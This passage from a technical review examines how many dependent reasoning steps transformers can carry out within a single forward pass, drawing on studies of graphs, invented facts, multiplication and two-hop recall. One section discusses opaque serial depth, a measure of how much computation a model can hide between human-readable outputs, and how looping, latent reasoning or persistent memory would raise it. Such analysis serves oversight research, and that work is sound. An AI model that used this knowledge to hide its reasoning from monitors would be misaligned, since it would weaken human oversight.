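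A small transformer can therefore carry out far more than eight dependent steps in one forward pass, on a task as hard as any in NC1. But the conditions were favourable. The networks trained on 100 million sequences, and the training data gave the correct running result after every permutation, not just the last, so every long problem came with all its shorter versions, much as in mixed-depth training. Merrill and Sabharwal also report the best of several training runs for each size. The small transformer of Xu and colleagues had none of these advantages, and extra layers did not get it past three steps.

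Merrill and Sabharwal's network for graph reachability uses 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 18 layers for a graph of *n* nodes. It finds which nodes are within one step of each other, then two, then four, and so on. To find whether *i* can reach *j* within four steps, it checks whether *i* can reach some node *k* within two steps and *k* can reach *j* within two more. With 32 layers, this works for graphs of up to 128 nodes.

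But the method needs a place to check every combination of *i*, *k* and *j*, so the prompt must include *n*³ blank tokens, or about 2.1 million for 128 nodes. It also uses some attention heads that can attend to later positions, which ordinary language models don't have. With 80 layers, the limit rises to 2.1 billion nodes, which Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded, but the prompt would need about 10^28 blank tokens. The result shows that depth need not be the obstacle, but it doesn't show that a commercial model could search such graphs.

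A model's ability to use doubling also depends on where the links are. In a graph puzzle, they are all in the prompt, so many positions can join links at once. In a factual question, the links are in the model's weights, and the prompt may name only the person at the start of the chain. To join "mother of" and "employer of" in advance, the network would need to represent the result for every person who might come up. That is probably impractical with millions of people, unless the model has memorized the combination. Hops through facts may therefore have to happen one after another. If so, they would use up layers faster than links in a prompt, even though the table puts the factual task in a lower class than reachability.

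### Chains that cannot be shortened

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves that for some tasks the number of layers must grow with the number of steps. This was the first such result for multi-layer networks that does not depend on an unproven conjecture.

In their task, the prompt contains *L* functions, written out as tables, and the network has to apply each one to the result of the one before. Every function after the first also needs a second input, called a setting here, and the settings come only at the end of the prompt. An ordinary language model cannot look ahead in the prompt, so it cannot use the settings at the positions that hold the functions. This prevents it from combining consecutive functions at those positions, which rules out doubling. The network has to wait until the end of the prompt and then apply the functions in order.

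A fairly small network with *L* + 1 layers can do this, but one with *L* layers fails unless it is very large. If every position could attend to the whole prompt, a number of layers proportional to log *L* would be enough. The order of the prompt can therefore matter as much as the number of steps. This fits Frydenlund's finding that his networks could learn star graphs when each edge came after the one it continued.

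The theorem also specifies how large is large enough to escape it. Let *H* be the number of attention heads in a layer, *d* the size of each head, *p* the number of bits per number and *n* the length of the prompt in tokens. An *L*-layer network cannot compose *L* functions if

*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)).

Solving for *n* gives the shortest prompt to which this applies:

*n* = (*H* × *d* × *p*)^(2^(4*L*)).

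Qwen 2.5-7B has 28 heads of size 128 and uses 16-bit numbers, so the product of the three is 57,344. If the model had only one layer, the exponent would be 2⁴ = 16, and the theorem would apply from about 10^76 tokens. The real model has 28 layers, which makes the exponent 2^112, or about 5 × 10^33, and the required prompt length roughly 10^(10^34) tokens. Kurtulush, who did this calculation, concludes that the bound does not apply at any physically possible length, and uses it only as inspiration for a benchmark study.

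An earlier theorem, in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), has a similar gap. It states that a single layer cannot reliably compose two functions, but it applies only when the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. The paper points out that language models fail on much smaller compositions, and those failures need some other explanation.

Chen and colleagues' theorem shows that doubling does not work for every chain. They also see it as a theoretical justification for experiments in which transformers struggled to multiply long numbers and solve logic puzzles, but that link is weak. The prompts were far too short for the theorem to apply, and multiplication is in TC0, so a lack of depth is not an obvious reason for the failures.

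### Opaque serial depth

Every standard transformer falls into the same circuit class, so circuit classes cannot distinguish one real model from another. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which can. It is the length of the longest computation a system can perform between points that a human can read. In a standard language model, every output token is such a point, so only the depth of a single forward pass counts.

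They define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's gates work on whole numbers and fractions instead of bits. Adding, multiplying or comparing two numbers, or applying a simple function to one number, counts as one operation. Adding *k* numbers takes ⌈log₂ *k*⌉ operations in sequence, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. The number of gates must not grow faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. Without this limit, the circuit could contain a huge table of answers, and any network would count as shallow.

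The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply by a weight (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four numbers (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
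| Total | | 9 |

They then did the same calculation for Google's open Gemma 3 models at their maximum prompt length.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

These are upper bounds because Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the operations in one circuit that implements the network, and a shallower one may exist. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a network of this size. Prompt length has little effect on the bound. For the 1B model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so going from about 1,000 tokens to about 32,000 adds only 40.

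Later in 2026, Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a variant called NLS depth. In this version, a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit can have at most 10^26 gates. They also define "readable" more precisely. Tokens qualify if they got their meaning from training on material that people can understand, such as text or code, and if the developers have not since repurposed them to encode some other kind of data. A chain of thought that becomes garbled during later training still counts as readable. They accept this compromise because it lets a developer work out a model's depth before training it.

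For a standard transformer, the formula is roughly

depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ prompt length⌉ + 17),

where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a prompt of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷). Each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the total is 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the prompt length would add 60 and doubling the width would add 240, but doubling the number of layers would add another 5,160.

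The two versions give different depths for the same network. For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood Research's detailed calculation gives 1,954, less than half the other version's 4,490, mainly because it uses more powerful gates that can merge several operations into one. Depths are therefore comparable only if they were calculated using the same method.

### Thousands of operations and seven steps

A model with a depth in the thousands can fail at a chain of eight links because depth and links are counted in different units. One operation in these depth counts can be as small as adding two numbers, while a latent step on a graph is a complete lookup, which requires at least one attention layer. In the 60-layer example, one such layer accounts for 86 operations.

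The depth also does not determine how many lookups the model can do. Sixty layers would allow about 60 lookups if each took one layer, seven if each took eight layers, and vastly more with pointer doubling. A depth of 5,160 is compatible with all of these, so it neither predicts nor contradicts a measured limit of seven. It is an upper bound, so it rules out only longer computations and leaves open whether training has produced weights that use the available depth for the task.

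The count can also include depth that is useless for reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, has 61 layers, each with two repeated normalization procedures of 100 operations, which add 12,200 operations to the count. These procedures work on only 16 numbers at a time and use no learned weights, so they could hardly carry out a hidden plan. Redwood Research regards this high score as a flaw in its definition.

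### Loops, latent reasoning and memory

Opaque serial depth is more useful for comparing architectures, where the differences can be much larger than these errors. Ordinary scaling raises it slowly. Redwood Research found that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth would increase by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has an opaque serial depth above 17,000.

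Some changes may even reduce depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automated tool to calculate a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are shallower. But their example had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, so some of the difference comes from the number of layers.

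Looping multiplies depth by the number of passes. If the 60-layer model ran its whole stack twice for each token, its depth would rise from 5,160 to about 10,320, an increase that would take several years of ordinary scaling. The reported looping in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would also increase depth, by an amount that depends on how much of the stack repeats and how often.

A few loops could be enough for tasks that allow doubling. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can solve reachability in graphs of any size if it repeats a two-layer block about log₂ *n* times, given the same blank tokens and attention to later positions as before. If it wrote that many tokens instead of looping, it would stay within TC0. For a general program, the number of loops would have to grow much faster.

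Latent-reasoning models, of which Meta's COCONUT is the best known, feed their internal state back into the first layer in place of a written token. Each latent step then adds the depth of a whole forward pass, because no readable token comes in between. If the 60-layer model took 1,000 such steps, its depth would be about 5.2 million. If a model stored its internal states in a lasting memory and read them back in later conversations, we could not calculate an upper bound on its depth from its layers, width and prompt length.

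Depth is harder to assign for models that carry a running state from token to token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give recurrent layers a depth proportional to the length of the text, since each state depends on the one before. Redwood Research counts only a moderate increase in depth for Mamba, which is also recurrent. Mamba's updates can be combined in pairs, like the permutations above, so a much shallower circuit can compute the same result.

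## Small models trained on arithmetic, facts and state tracking

Adding layers did not get a small network past three steps on star graphs, but a better way of training it did, so the difficulty was in learning a method. Small models trained from scratch are the easiest way to test whether other kinds of reasoning pose the same difficulty, because experimenters control all of the training data. Researchers have trained such models on invented facts, multiplication, chains of additions and subtractions, word problems and permutations.

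### Invented facts

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, came closest to repeating the star-graph experiment in another domain. They invented 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "employer", and wrote a profile of each person with one fact per relation ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert"). The people form five groups of 100, and every relation leads from one group to the next, so a chain of up to four relations starting in the first group always has exactly one answer. An example of a two-hop question is "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" A smaller version had 250 people and 10 relations.

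The training text contained every profile and a random selection of the questions, each with only its final answer. Each network used the 12-layer GPT-2 Small design, was trained on questions of a single depth, and was then tested on new questions of that depth. As on star graphs, it could not learn a method for shallower questions and extend it to deeper ones, but it could learn each fact separately from the profiles.

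With 20,000 questions in the large world, the network reached 99.9% on two hops but only 2.5% on three, where guessing would give 1%. Yao and colleagues then multiplied the number of questions by fixed factors of up to 100. The table shows the smallest number they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy, and its share of all possible questions.

| Hops | Small world: questions | Share of possible | Large world: questions | Share of possible |
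|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 80% | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 40% | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 16% | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. The results are consistent with this, but they cover only three depths in each world, the growth factors are coarse, and nobody tried fewer questions for two hops. The transition from failure to success is abrupt, as it was on star graphs. In the large world, training on one million four-hop questions gave 6.3% accuracy, and training on two million gave 100%.

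In the small world, larger models, with up to 770 million parameters, needed the same number of training questions as GPT-2 Small. Starting from the pretrained GPT-2 Small did not help either. In the small world, it raised the number of questions needed for four hops from 80,000 to 200,000, though this comes from a single run.

A discovery ceiling evidently depends heavily on the training budget. Xu and colleagues trained their small transformer on 100,000 graphs per run. With 100,000 questions, the ceiling for invented facts would have been two hops in the large world and at least four in the small one, even though the network and the kind of task were the same in both.

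Yao and colleagues investigated why deeper questions need so much more training data by restricting the first two relations in four-hop questions. With both relations fixed, the network learned four hops from only 20,000 questions. They conclude that the amount of data needed depends on the number of possible combinations of relations, not on the number of facts in the chain. But this restriction may also shorten the chain. If the first two relations never change, they always lead from a given person to the same other person, so the network can learn both hops as one lookup with 100 entries. That would leave little more than a two-hop problem, which also took 20,000 questions to learn.

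Adding easier questions reduced the number of four-hop questions needed, but only when the network trained on the easier ones first. Yao and colleagues added 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions to the four-hop training set. A network that saw all of them together from the start still needed two million four-hop questions. One that began with two hops, then added three, then four, needed 100,000, or 232,000 questions in total with the easier ones. The requirement still rose with depth, since three hops took only 40,000 questions with this kind of training.

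Simple mixing helped surprisingly little, given that an even mix of depths was enough for a six-layer network to learn to search 20 steps ahead in graphs. Yao and colleagues may have included too few of the easier questions. Their mix contained half as many three-hop questions as a network needs to learn three hops directly, while the graph network trained on 883 million examples. They varied only the number of four-hop questions, so they did not test whether more of the easier ones would have helped.

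Measurements during training fit the idea that a network trained on questions of a single depth has to learn all the hops at once. In the network that saw only four-hop questions, the parts that handle the first three hops appeared together, about 17,000 updates into a training run of 40,000. With the ordered training, the part for the first hop appeared early, and the later parts built on it.

They also varied the number of layers, using the small world and the amount of data that a 12-layer network needs for each depth.

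| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

To exceed 90%, a network needed three layers for two hops, four layers for three hops and five layers for four hops. One would expect this pattern if a network has to follow facts stored in its weights one hop at a time and cannot join hops in pairs. The shallow networks might have done better with more data, so the table does not prove that they had too few layers.

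Yao and colleagues support the pattern with a theorem. If the attention pattern does not depend on the person the question starts from, then for some sets of relations the number of layers *L* must satisfy

*L* ≥ *k* / (8 × *p* × *d* × *H*),

where *k* is the number of hops, *p* the bits per number, *d* the width and *H* the number of attention heads in a layer. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768 and 12 heads. With 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem requires a second layer only for chains of more than 1.2 million hops. It shows that layers must eventually increase with depth, but it can't explain why four hops took five layers.

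Ordinary text probably helps networks learn to combine facts much less than these training sets did. According to the survey by Pan and colleagues, networks often memorize their training questions first, then much later suddenly start to combine facts they have not seen combined. This happens sooner when the training data contain more combined facts for each single fact, and natural text often contains too few for it to happen. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) also cites evidence that models struggle to combine two facts from different paragraphs. In the invented worlds, the facts to be combined were always in different profiles, and the networks learned to combine them only when trained on thousands of worked combinations.

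### Multiplication and the removal of written steps

Multiplication is not a good measure of depth, because a circuit can do most of the computation in parallel. But ordinary training on it fails in a similar way. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) succeeded by first training a model to write out long multiplication, then removing the written steps from the training examples a few at a time. Xu and colleagues later used this method to get their small transformer to six steps on star graphs.

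The example below is 12 × 34, with all numbers written backwards so that the units come first. The steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408.

```
Stage 0:   2 1 × 4 3   steps: 8 4 + 0 6 3   answer: 8 0 4
Stage 1:   2 1 × 4 3   steps: 4 + 0 6 3     answer: 8 0 4
Stage 2:   2 1 × 4 3   steps: + 0 6 3       answer: 8 0 4
Stage 3:   2 1 × 4 3   steps: 0 6 3         answer: 8 0 4
Stage 4:   2 1 × 4 3   steps: 6 3           answer: 8 0 4
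Stage 5:   2 1 × 4 3   steps: 3             answer: 8 0 4
Stage 6:   2 1 × 4 3   steps: (none)        answer: 8 0 4
```

Each stage of training removes one more token from the written steps, while the remaining steps still contain most of the method. Multiplying two seven-digit numbers takes 148 tokens of written steps. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the training data, so removing all the steps took about 19 passes.

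Removing a token changes the task abruptly, so the researchers reset the optimizer (the part of the training software that adjusts the weights) each time. About 2% of the time, they removed more tokens than scheduled to prepare the model for the next stage. On seven-digit numbers, accuracy fell when they left out either measure, removed 16 tokens per pass, or removed tokens from the end of the steps first instead of the beginning.

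They applied this to the pretrained GPT-2 Small, with 808,000 training problems for each size of number.

| Digits in each number | Ordinary training on answers | Gradual removal of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% |

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used an earlier method, training one model to imitate the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. The trained model reached 97% accuracy with four-digit numbers but only 10% with five-digit numbers. When the written steps were instead removed gradually, GPT-2 Small could do without some of them on 11-digit numbers, but not all.

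The gains were smaller on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Gradually removing the written steps raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy from 13% to 30%, compared with 41% when it wrote them out. The larger Mistral 7B rose from 38% to 51%, compared with 68% with written steps, while the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 rose only from 28% to 31%, compared with 74%. Word problems may be harder to learn to solve without written steps because each needs its own sequence of steps, whereas multiplication always follows the same procedure.

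Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied the cause of the failure in a much smaller network, with two layers and four attention heads, trained from scratch on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers. The network got about 1% of the answers right after ordinary training and 100% after gradual removal. A 12-layer network with ordinary training also got about 1% right. Two layers are therefore enough, and ordinary training had failed to teach the network a method it could carry out.

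Each digit of a product depends on the sum of the digit products for its column and the carry from the column to its right. In 12 × 34, the ones column is 2 × 4 = 8, with nothing to carry. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408.

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
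|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth column from the right contains four digit products and depends on six more through the carry. With ordinary training, the network first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right. It never learned the four middle digits, even though they were the only remaining source of error. Bai and colleagues conclude that it had settled into a partial solution that ignored the more distant digits. An all-or-nothing reward would explain why it stayed there, since a middle digit is only the last digit of a sum, and a network that includes nine of the ten products will usually still get it wrong.

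To test their diagnosis, they also trained the network to predict the running sum at each digit of the answer. With this extra task and no written steps, the two-layer network reached 99%. The method is still intermediate supervision, and it requires already knowing which intermediate value matters.

More data or a larger model may also be enough. GPT-2 Small got 29% of four-digit problems right with ordinary training, but it started from pretrained weights and saw ten times as many examples as the two-layer network. Deng and colleagues also list MathGLM-2B, an arithmetic model with two billion parameters, which reached 95% on four-digit problems and 90% on five-digit problems without written steps. Bai and colleagues' claim that scaling does not help therefore holds only for the range they tested.

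All of these networks multiply over several forward passes, because the answer to a four-digit problem has eight digits and each digit takes its own pass. The two-layer network uses this by computing digit products at earlier positions, including the positions of answer digits it has already written, and looking them up later.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication seems to involve distant digits only because numbers are written in a line. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, the calculation is local, and a network with 321 parameters can do it by repeating one local operation. Such a network is not limited to a fixed stack of layers, so its success doesn't show how much a transformer can compute without writing out intermediate steps. But it suggests that the layout of a problem can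 make a method much easier to find, as the order of the edges did on star graphs.

### Chains of additions and subtractions

Chains of small calculations are a better measure of depth than multiplication. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on problems like this one, which asks for the value of `c`:

```
a = 6 + 2
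b = a - 3
c = 4 + b
```

The numbers wrap around after 22, like hours on a clock, so that every number is a single token. A random guess is right about 4% of the time. The training set mixed problems of one to five steps and gave only the final answers.

When the lines came in the order of the calculation, the network solved every problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones, although it had not been trained on problems of these lengths. Memorization can't explain this, because Lin and colleagues excluded test problems that began with the same calculations as training problems. When they let each position attend only to its own line, the network failed completely, but its accuracy recovered quickly once each position could also attend to the previous line. The network evidently calculated the result of each line and used it in the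 next.

When the network was trained on problems with shuffled lines, its accuracy fell steadily with depth. On test problems in random order, it scored 100% at two steps, 83% at three, 53% at four and 37% at five. These scores combine results from two very different kinds of problem, so the steady decline doesn't show that the ability itself fades gradually.

In the example above, `c` equals 6 + 2 − 3 + 4. A network can get this right by adding up all the numbers with the signs in front of them, in any order and without working out `a` or `b`. The shortcut fails if the second line is `b = 3 - a`, because this reverses the signs of the 6 and the 2. On five-step problems in random order, the network scored 90% if no line subtracted a variable, 9% if one did, and 3% if two did, which is no better than guessing.

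Each line after the first has a one in four chance of subtracting a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems contain no such line. At 90% accuracy, these problems contribute about 28 of the 37 percentage points. Most of the network's success at five steps therefore comes from problems that don't require dependent steps.

The training set contained many easy problems, but they did not lead the network to a method that worked on the hard ones. Perhaps the easy problems also rewarded the shortcut, which already solves three quarters of two-step problems. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness with more data and with other models. Training on a mix of depths may help only if the method that works on shallow problems also works on deeper ones.

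### Word problems with written solutions

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated school-style problems about quantities that depend on each other, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom and the number of classrooms in each school. They put the sentences in random order. The problems took up to 15 operations in one training set and up to 21 in another. A GPT-2 trained on such problems solved 99% of new ones and also generalized to longer problems than any it had seen.

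The network wrote out its solution one operation at a time, so these numbers do not measure latent depth. It did silently decide which quantities to compute. It almost never computed one that the question did not need, so it must have traced the dependencies before it started writing. This resembles the star graph task, where success depends on choosing the right first node.

The number of operations in a problem overstates how much silent tracing it takes to work out which quantities the solution needs. One of their examples has seven operations and asks for *c*, where *c* = *B* × *w* and *B* = *p* + *W*. Two lookups, from *c* to *B* and from *B* to *p*, are enough to establish that the solution needs *p*, even though five calculations in a row depend on *p* in the written solution.

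Ye and colleagues found that depth mattered even when the networks wrote out their solutions. A 16-layer network of width 576 solved longer problems than a four-layer network of width 1,920, which had twice as many parameters. They attribute this to the silent planning. The training data contained no instructions for planning, but every example included a complete solution without unnecessary steps, and easy problems were more common than hard ones. This is far more guidance than a star-graph network gets from one correct node.

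### Permutations

Composing permutations is the standard test of state tracking, which means keeping track of something as it changes. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks got much further on it than any of the networks above, handling about four permutations per layer with six layers and 13 per layer with 24 layers. They must therefore have combined many permutations in parallel rather than applying one per layer.

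Yao and colleagues point out that questions about facts can contain the same task of tracking permutations. If there are only five people, and each relation matches every person to one of the five without matching two people to the same one, then each relation is a permutation. A *k*-hop question asks where one person ends up after *k* of these permutations. Yet their own networks needed about one more layer for each additional hop, and two million training questions to learn four-hop questions.

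The difference is partly due to training, which gave the permutation networks every running result, and probably partly due to the tasks. Five objects can be rearranged in only 120 ways, so a network can easily represent the result of combining two permutations. To combine two relations, it would have to represent which person each of 100 people maps to.

The problems of Lin and colleagues are also a form of state tracking, since each line after the first rearranges the 23 possible values. A parallel method always works here too. Every line that subtracts a variable reverses the signs of all earlier numbers, so a network could count the reversals that follow each number and then add up the signed numbers. If the lines were shuffled, it would first have to work out their order. The network trained on shuffled lines did not learn to do this reliably, as its failures on problems with subtracted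 variables show.

### How the results compare with star graphs

In this table, "final answers" means that training gave no intermediate results for the problems themselves.

| Domain and study | Greatest depth reached | Depths in training | Supervision | Training examples | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star graphs, Xu and colleagues | 3 steps | one | final answers | 100,000 | 8 to 32 |
| Star graphs, Xu and colleagues | 6 steps, two branches only | one | written steps, gradually removed | 100,000 | 8 |
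| Graph search, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* | 20 steps | 1 to 20, mixed evenly | next node | 883 million | 6 |
| Facts, Yao and colleagues | 4 hops, the most they tried | one | final answers | 2 million (large world) | 12 |
| Facts, Yao and colleagues | 4 hops, the most they tried | 2 to 4, easiest first | final answers | 232,000 (large world) | 12 |
| Multiplication, Bai and colleagues | fails at 4 digits | one size | final answers | 80,800 | 2 or 12 |
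| Multiplication, Deng and colleagues | 9 digits | one size | written steps, gradually removed | 808,000 | 12 |
| Arithmetic chains in order, Lin and colleagues | 7 steps | 1 to 5, mixed | final answers | about 200,000, plus one-step problems | 12 |
| Arithmetic chains, shuffled, Lin and colleagues | 2 steps reliably | 1 to 5, mixed | final answers | about 200,000, plus one-step problems | 12 |
| Word problems, Ye and colleagues | more than 21 operations, written out | 1 to 21, mixed | complete solutions | generated by a program | mostly 12 |
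| Permutations, Merrill and Sabharwal | about 310 | all lengths within each sequence | running results | 100 million | 24 |

Only the first row on facts is closely comparable to the star-graph ceiling of three steps. In both experiments, the networks trained on final answers at a single depth, and either learned the whole method or stayed close to guessing. But Yao and colleagues kept adding data until their networks succeeded, which Xu and colleagues did not do. Star graphs may well be the harder task, since Frydenlund's networks failed at four steps even with 100 million graphs, 50 times the number of examples needed to learn four hops in the large world. A factual question lists the relations to follow in order, whereas nothing in a star graph indicates that the network should start at the target and work backwards.

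The two failures may also have different causes. Yao and colleagues believe that facts are hard to learn because of the many combinations of relations. That can't explain the failure on star graphs, which have only one relation, the link between neighbouring nodes.

The multiplication and star-graph results are both examples of networks failing to discover a method, but their depths cannot be compared because the number of digits is not the number of dependent steps. In both domains, gradual removal led to methods that the same kind of network had not found when trained on answers alone. Those methods still failed on harder cases, namely 11-digit multiplication and four-step graphs with three or more branches.

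The arithmetic chains, word problems and permutations are comparable to the mixed-depth graph search because their training included shallow problems or intermediate results. Their greater depths therefore do not contradict a ceiling of three for networks trained on a single depth. One could test whether arithmetic has such a ceiling by training separate networks on chains of exactly four, five and six steps, with shuffled lines, final answers only and enough subtracted variables to prevent the shortcut.

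## Chains of facts in large pretrained models

Yao and colleagues had to give their small networks thousands of worked combinations before the networks could join two invented facts. Large pretrained models have already learned many real facts, but they also often fail to join two of them without a chain of thought. Xu and colleagues cite two studies of such failures as a sign that the depth ceiling may not be specific to planning. One of them, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), supports a general depth limit much less than the citation suggests.

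### Invented couples and their birthplaces

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" takes two hops. The person or thing that links the two facts, here Hay, is called the bridge. Because the people and cities are fictional, a model can't know the answer from its earlier training.

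They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, with every fact in a separate document and in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with a chain of thought. For the other 243, the training data included only the two separate facts, and the test consisted of two-hop questions about these 243 chains.

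All four models learned the separate facts and could combine them fairly well in a chain of thought. Without one, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers also measured the probability each model gave to the right city. It was about the same as for a city taken from another couple's chain, so there was no sign of an ability too weak to show up in the accuracy scores.

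The failure is probably not due to facts being stored in the wrong layers. If a model looks up Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts ended up in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, but accuracy stayed at about chance. Training the model to represent the bridge in a middle layer did not help either, because what it learned did not carry over to new couples.

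Llama did score above chance when both facts of a chain were in the same training document, and when the researchers skipped the fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, along with those of ten other couples. But the result with shared documents may not involve two hops. Balesni and colleagues point out that if a document mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing, the model can learn to link Russ directly to Showing.

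Their last experiment is more convincing. They trained Llama on facts that connect invented people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked questions such as who created Nadia's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. No document from its earlier training could have linked an invented person to the creator of Scala, so the model must have combined the two facts itself. It would have scored about 65% if it had combined every pair of facts it could recall, so its actual score was just under a third of the maximum.

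Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can join two separately learned facts if one of them is natural. But the natural fact was always second, and the reverse order might well fail. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained from scratch could join new pairs only if the second fact had already served as a second hop in training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that models never joined facts about people who had appeared only in single facts. Real facts about Scala have probably been combined with many others on the internet, while Hay's birthplace had never been combined with any.

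### A failure of storage or of depth

All of these questions take two hops, but whether the models could answer them depended on how they had learned the facts. A limit on the number of steps would not predict that. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to solve star graphs of five steps, or about four dependent lookups. When Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned the same version on invented facts, it could not combine two of them, which a five-step ceiling can't explain.

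Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem is how a model stores a new fact. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce the name "Hay" as output. To look up Hay's birthplace, the model needs an internal state like the one it has when it reads "Hay" as input, and nothing in the training makes the state that produces the name resemble the state that comes from reading it. The problem disappears if the model writes out a chain of thought, because it can read the name it has just written.

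*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested a version of this idea. Shi fine-tuned three models of seven to eight billion parameters on altered facts, for instance that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked two-hop questions, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. The models recalled 97–100% of the new facts but answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51–54% on the same chains with the original facts.

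Shi then replaced the model's internal state at the phrase describing the person's country with its state when reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence. In Qwen 2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. The model could therefore do the second hop when given the bridge in the right form.

Shi also built this into training by adding a term that pulls the model's state at phrases such as "the country of citizenship of" a person towards its state on reading "Japan". Accuracy on the altered facts rose to between 62% and 71%. On the half-invented facts of Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B improved from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question names the real item. The number of layers in the models and the number of hops in the questions did not change.

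This is good evidence for the storage explanation, but it comes from a single preprint and doesn't cover the case in which models failed completely. In all of Shi's tests, the bridge was something the model already knew, such as Japan, not a newly invented person such as Hay. The added term is also a form of intermediate supervision, much like the running sums that Bai and colleagues used for multiplication. The result shows that the failure can be repaired, but ordinary training on answers may still not be enough.

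A second possible reason for the failure on invented couples is too little data. The models saw only 450 different two-hop questions, while the small networks of Yao and colleagues needed roughly nine times as many, even in their smaller world. Balesni and colleagues may therefore have run into a discovery ceiling. In that respect the comparison with star graphs is fair, since in both cases training failed to teach a method. But a discovery ceiling is weak evidence of how many steps a model can carry out. Balesni and colleagues also warn that artificial set-ups like theirs can produce spurious failures.

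### Countries and years

Real facts avoid this artificiality, but they make shortcuts possible again. Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It is meant to first work out the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But Johansson is American, so the model might name the United States without working out the year.

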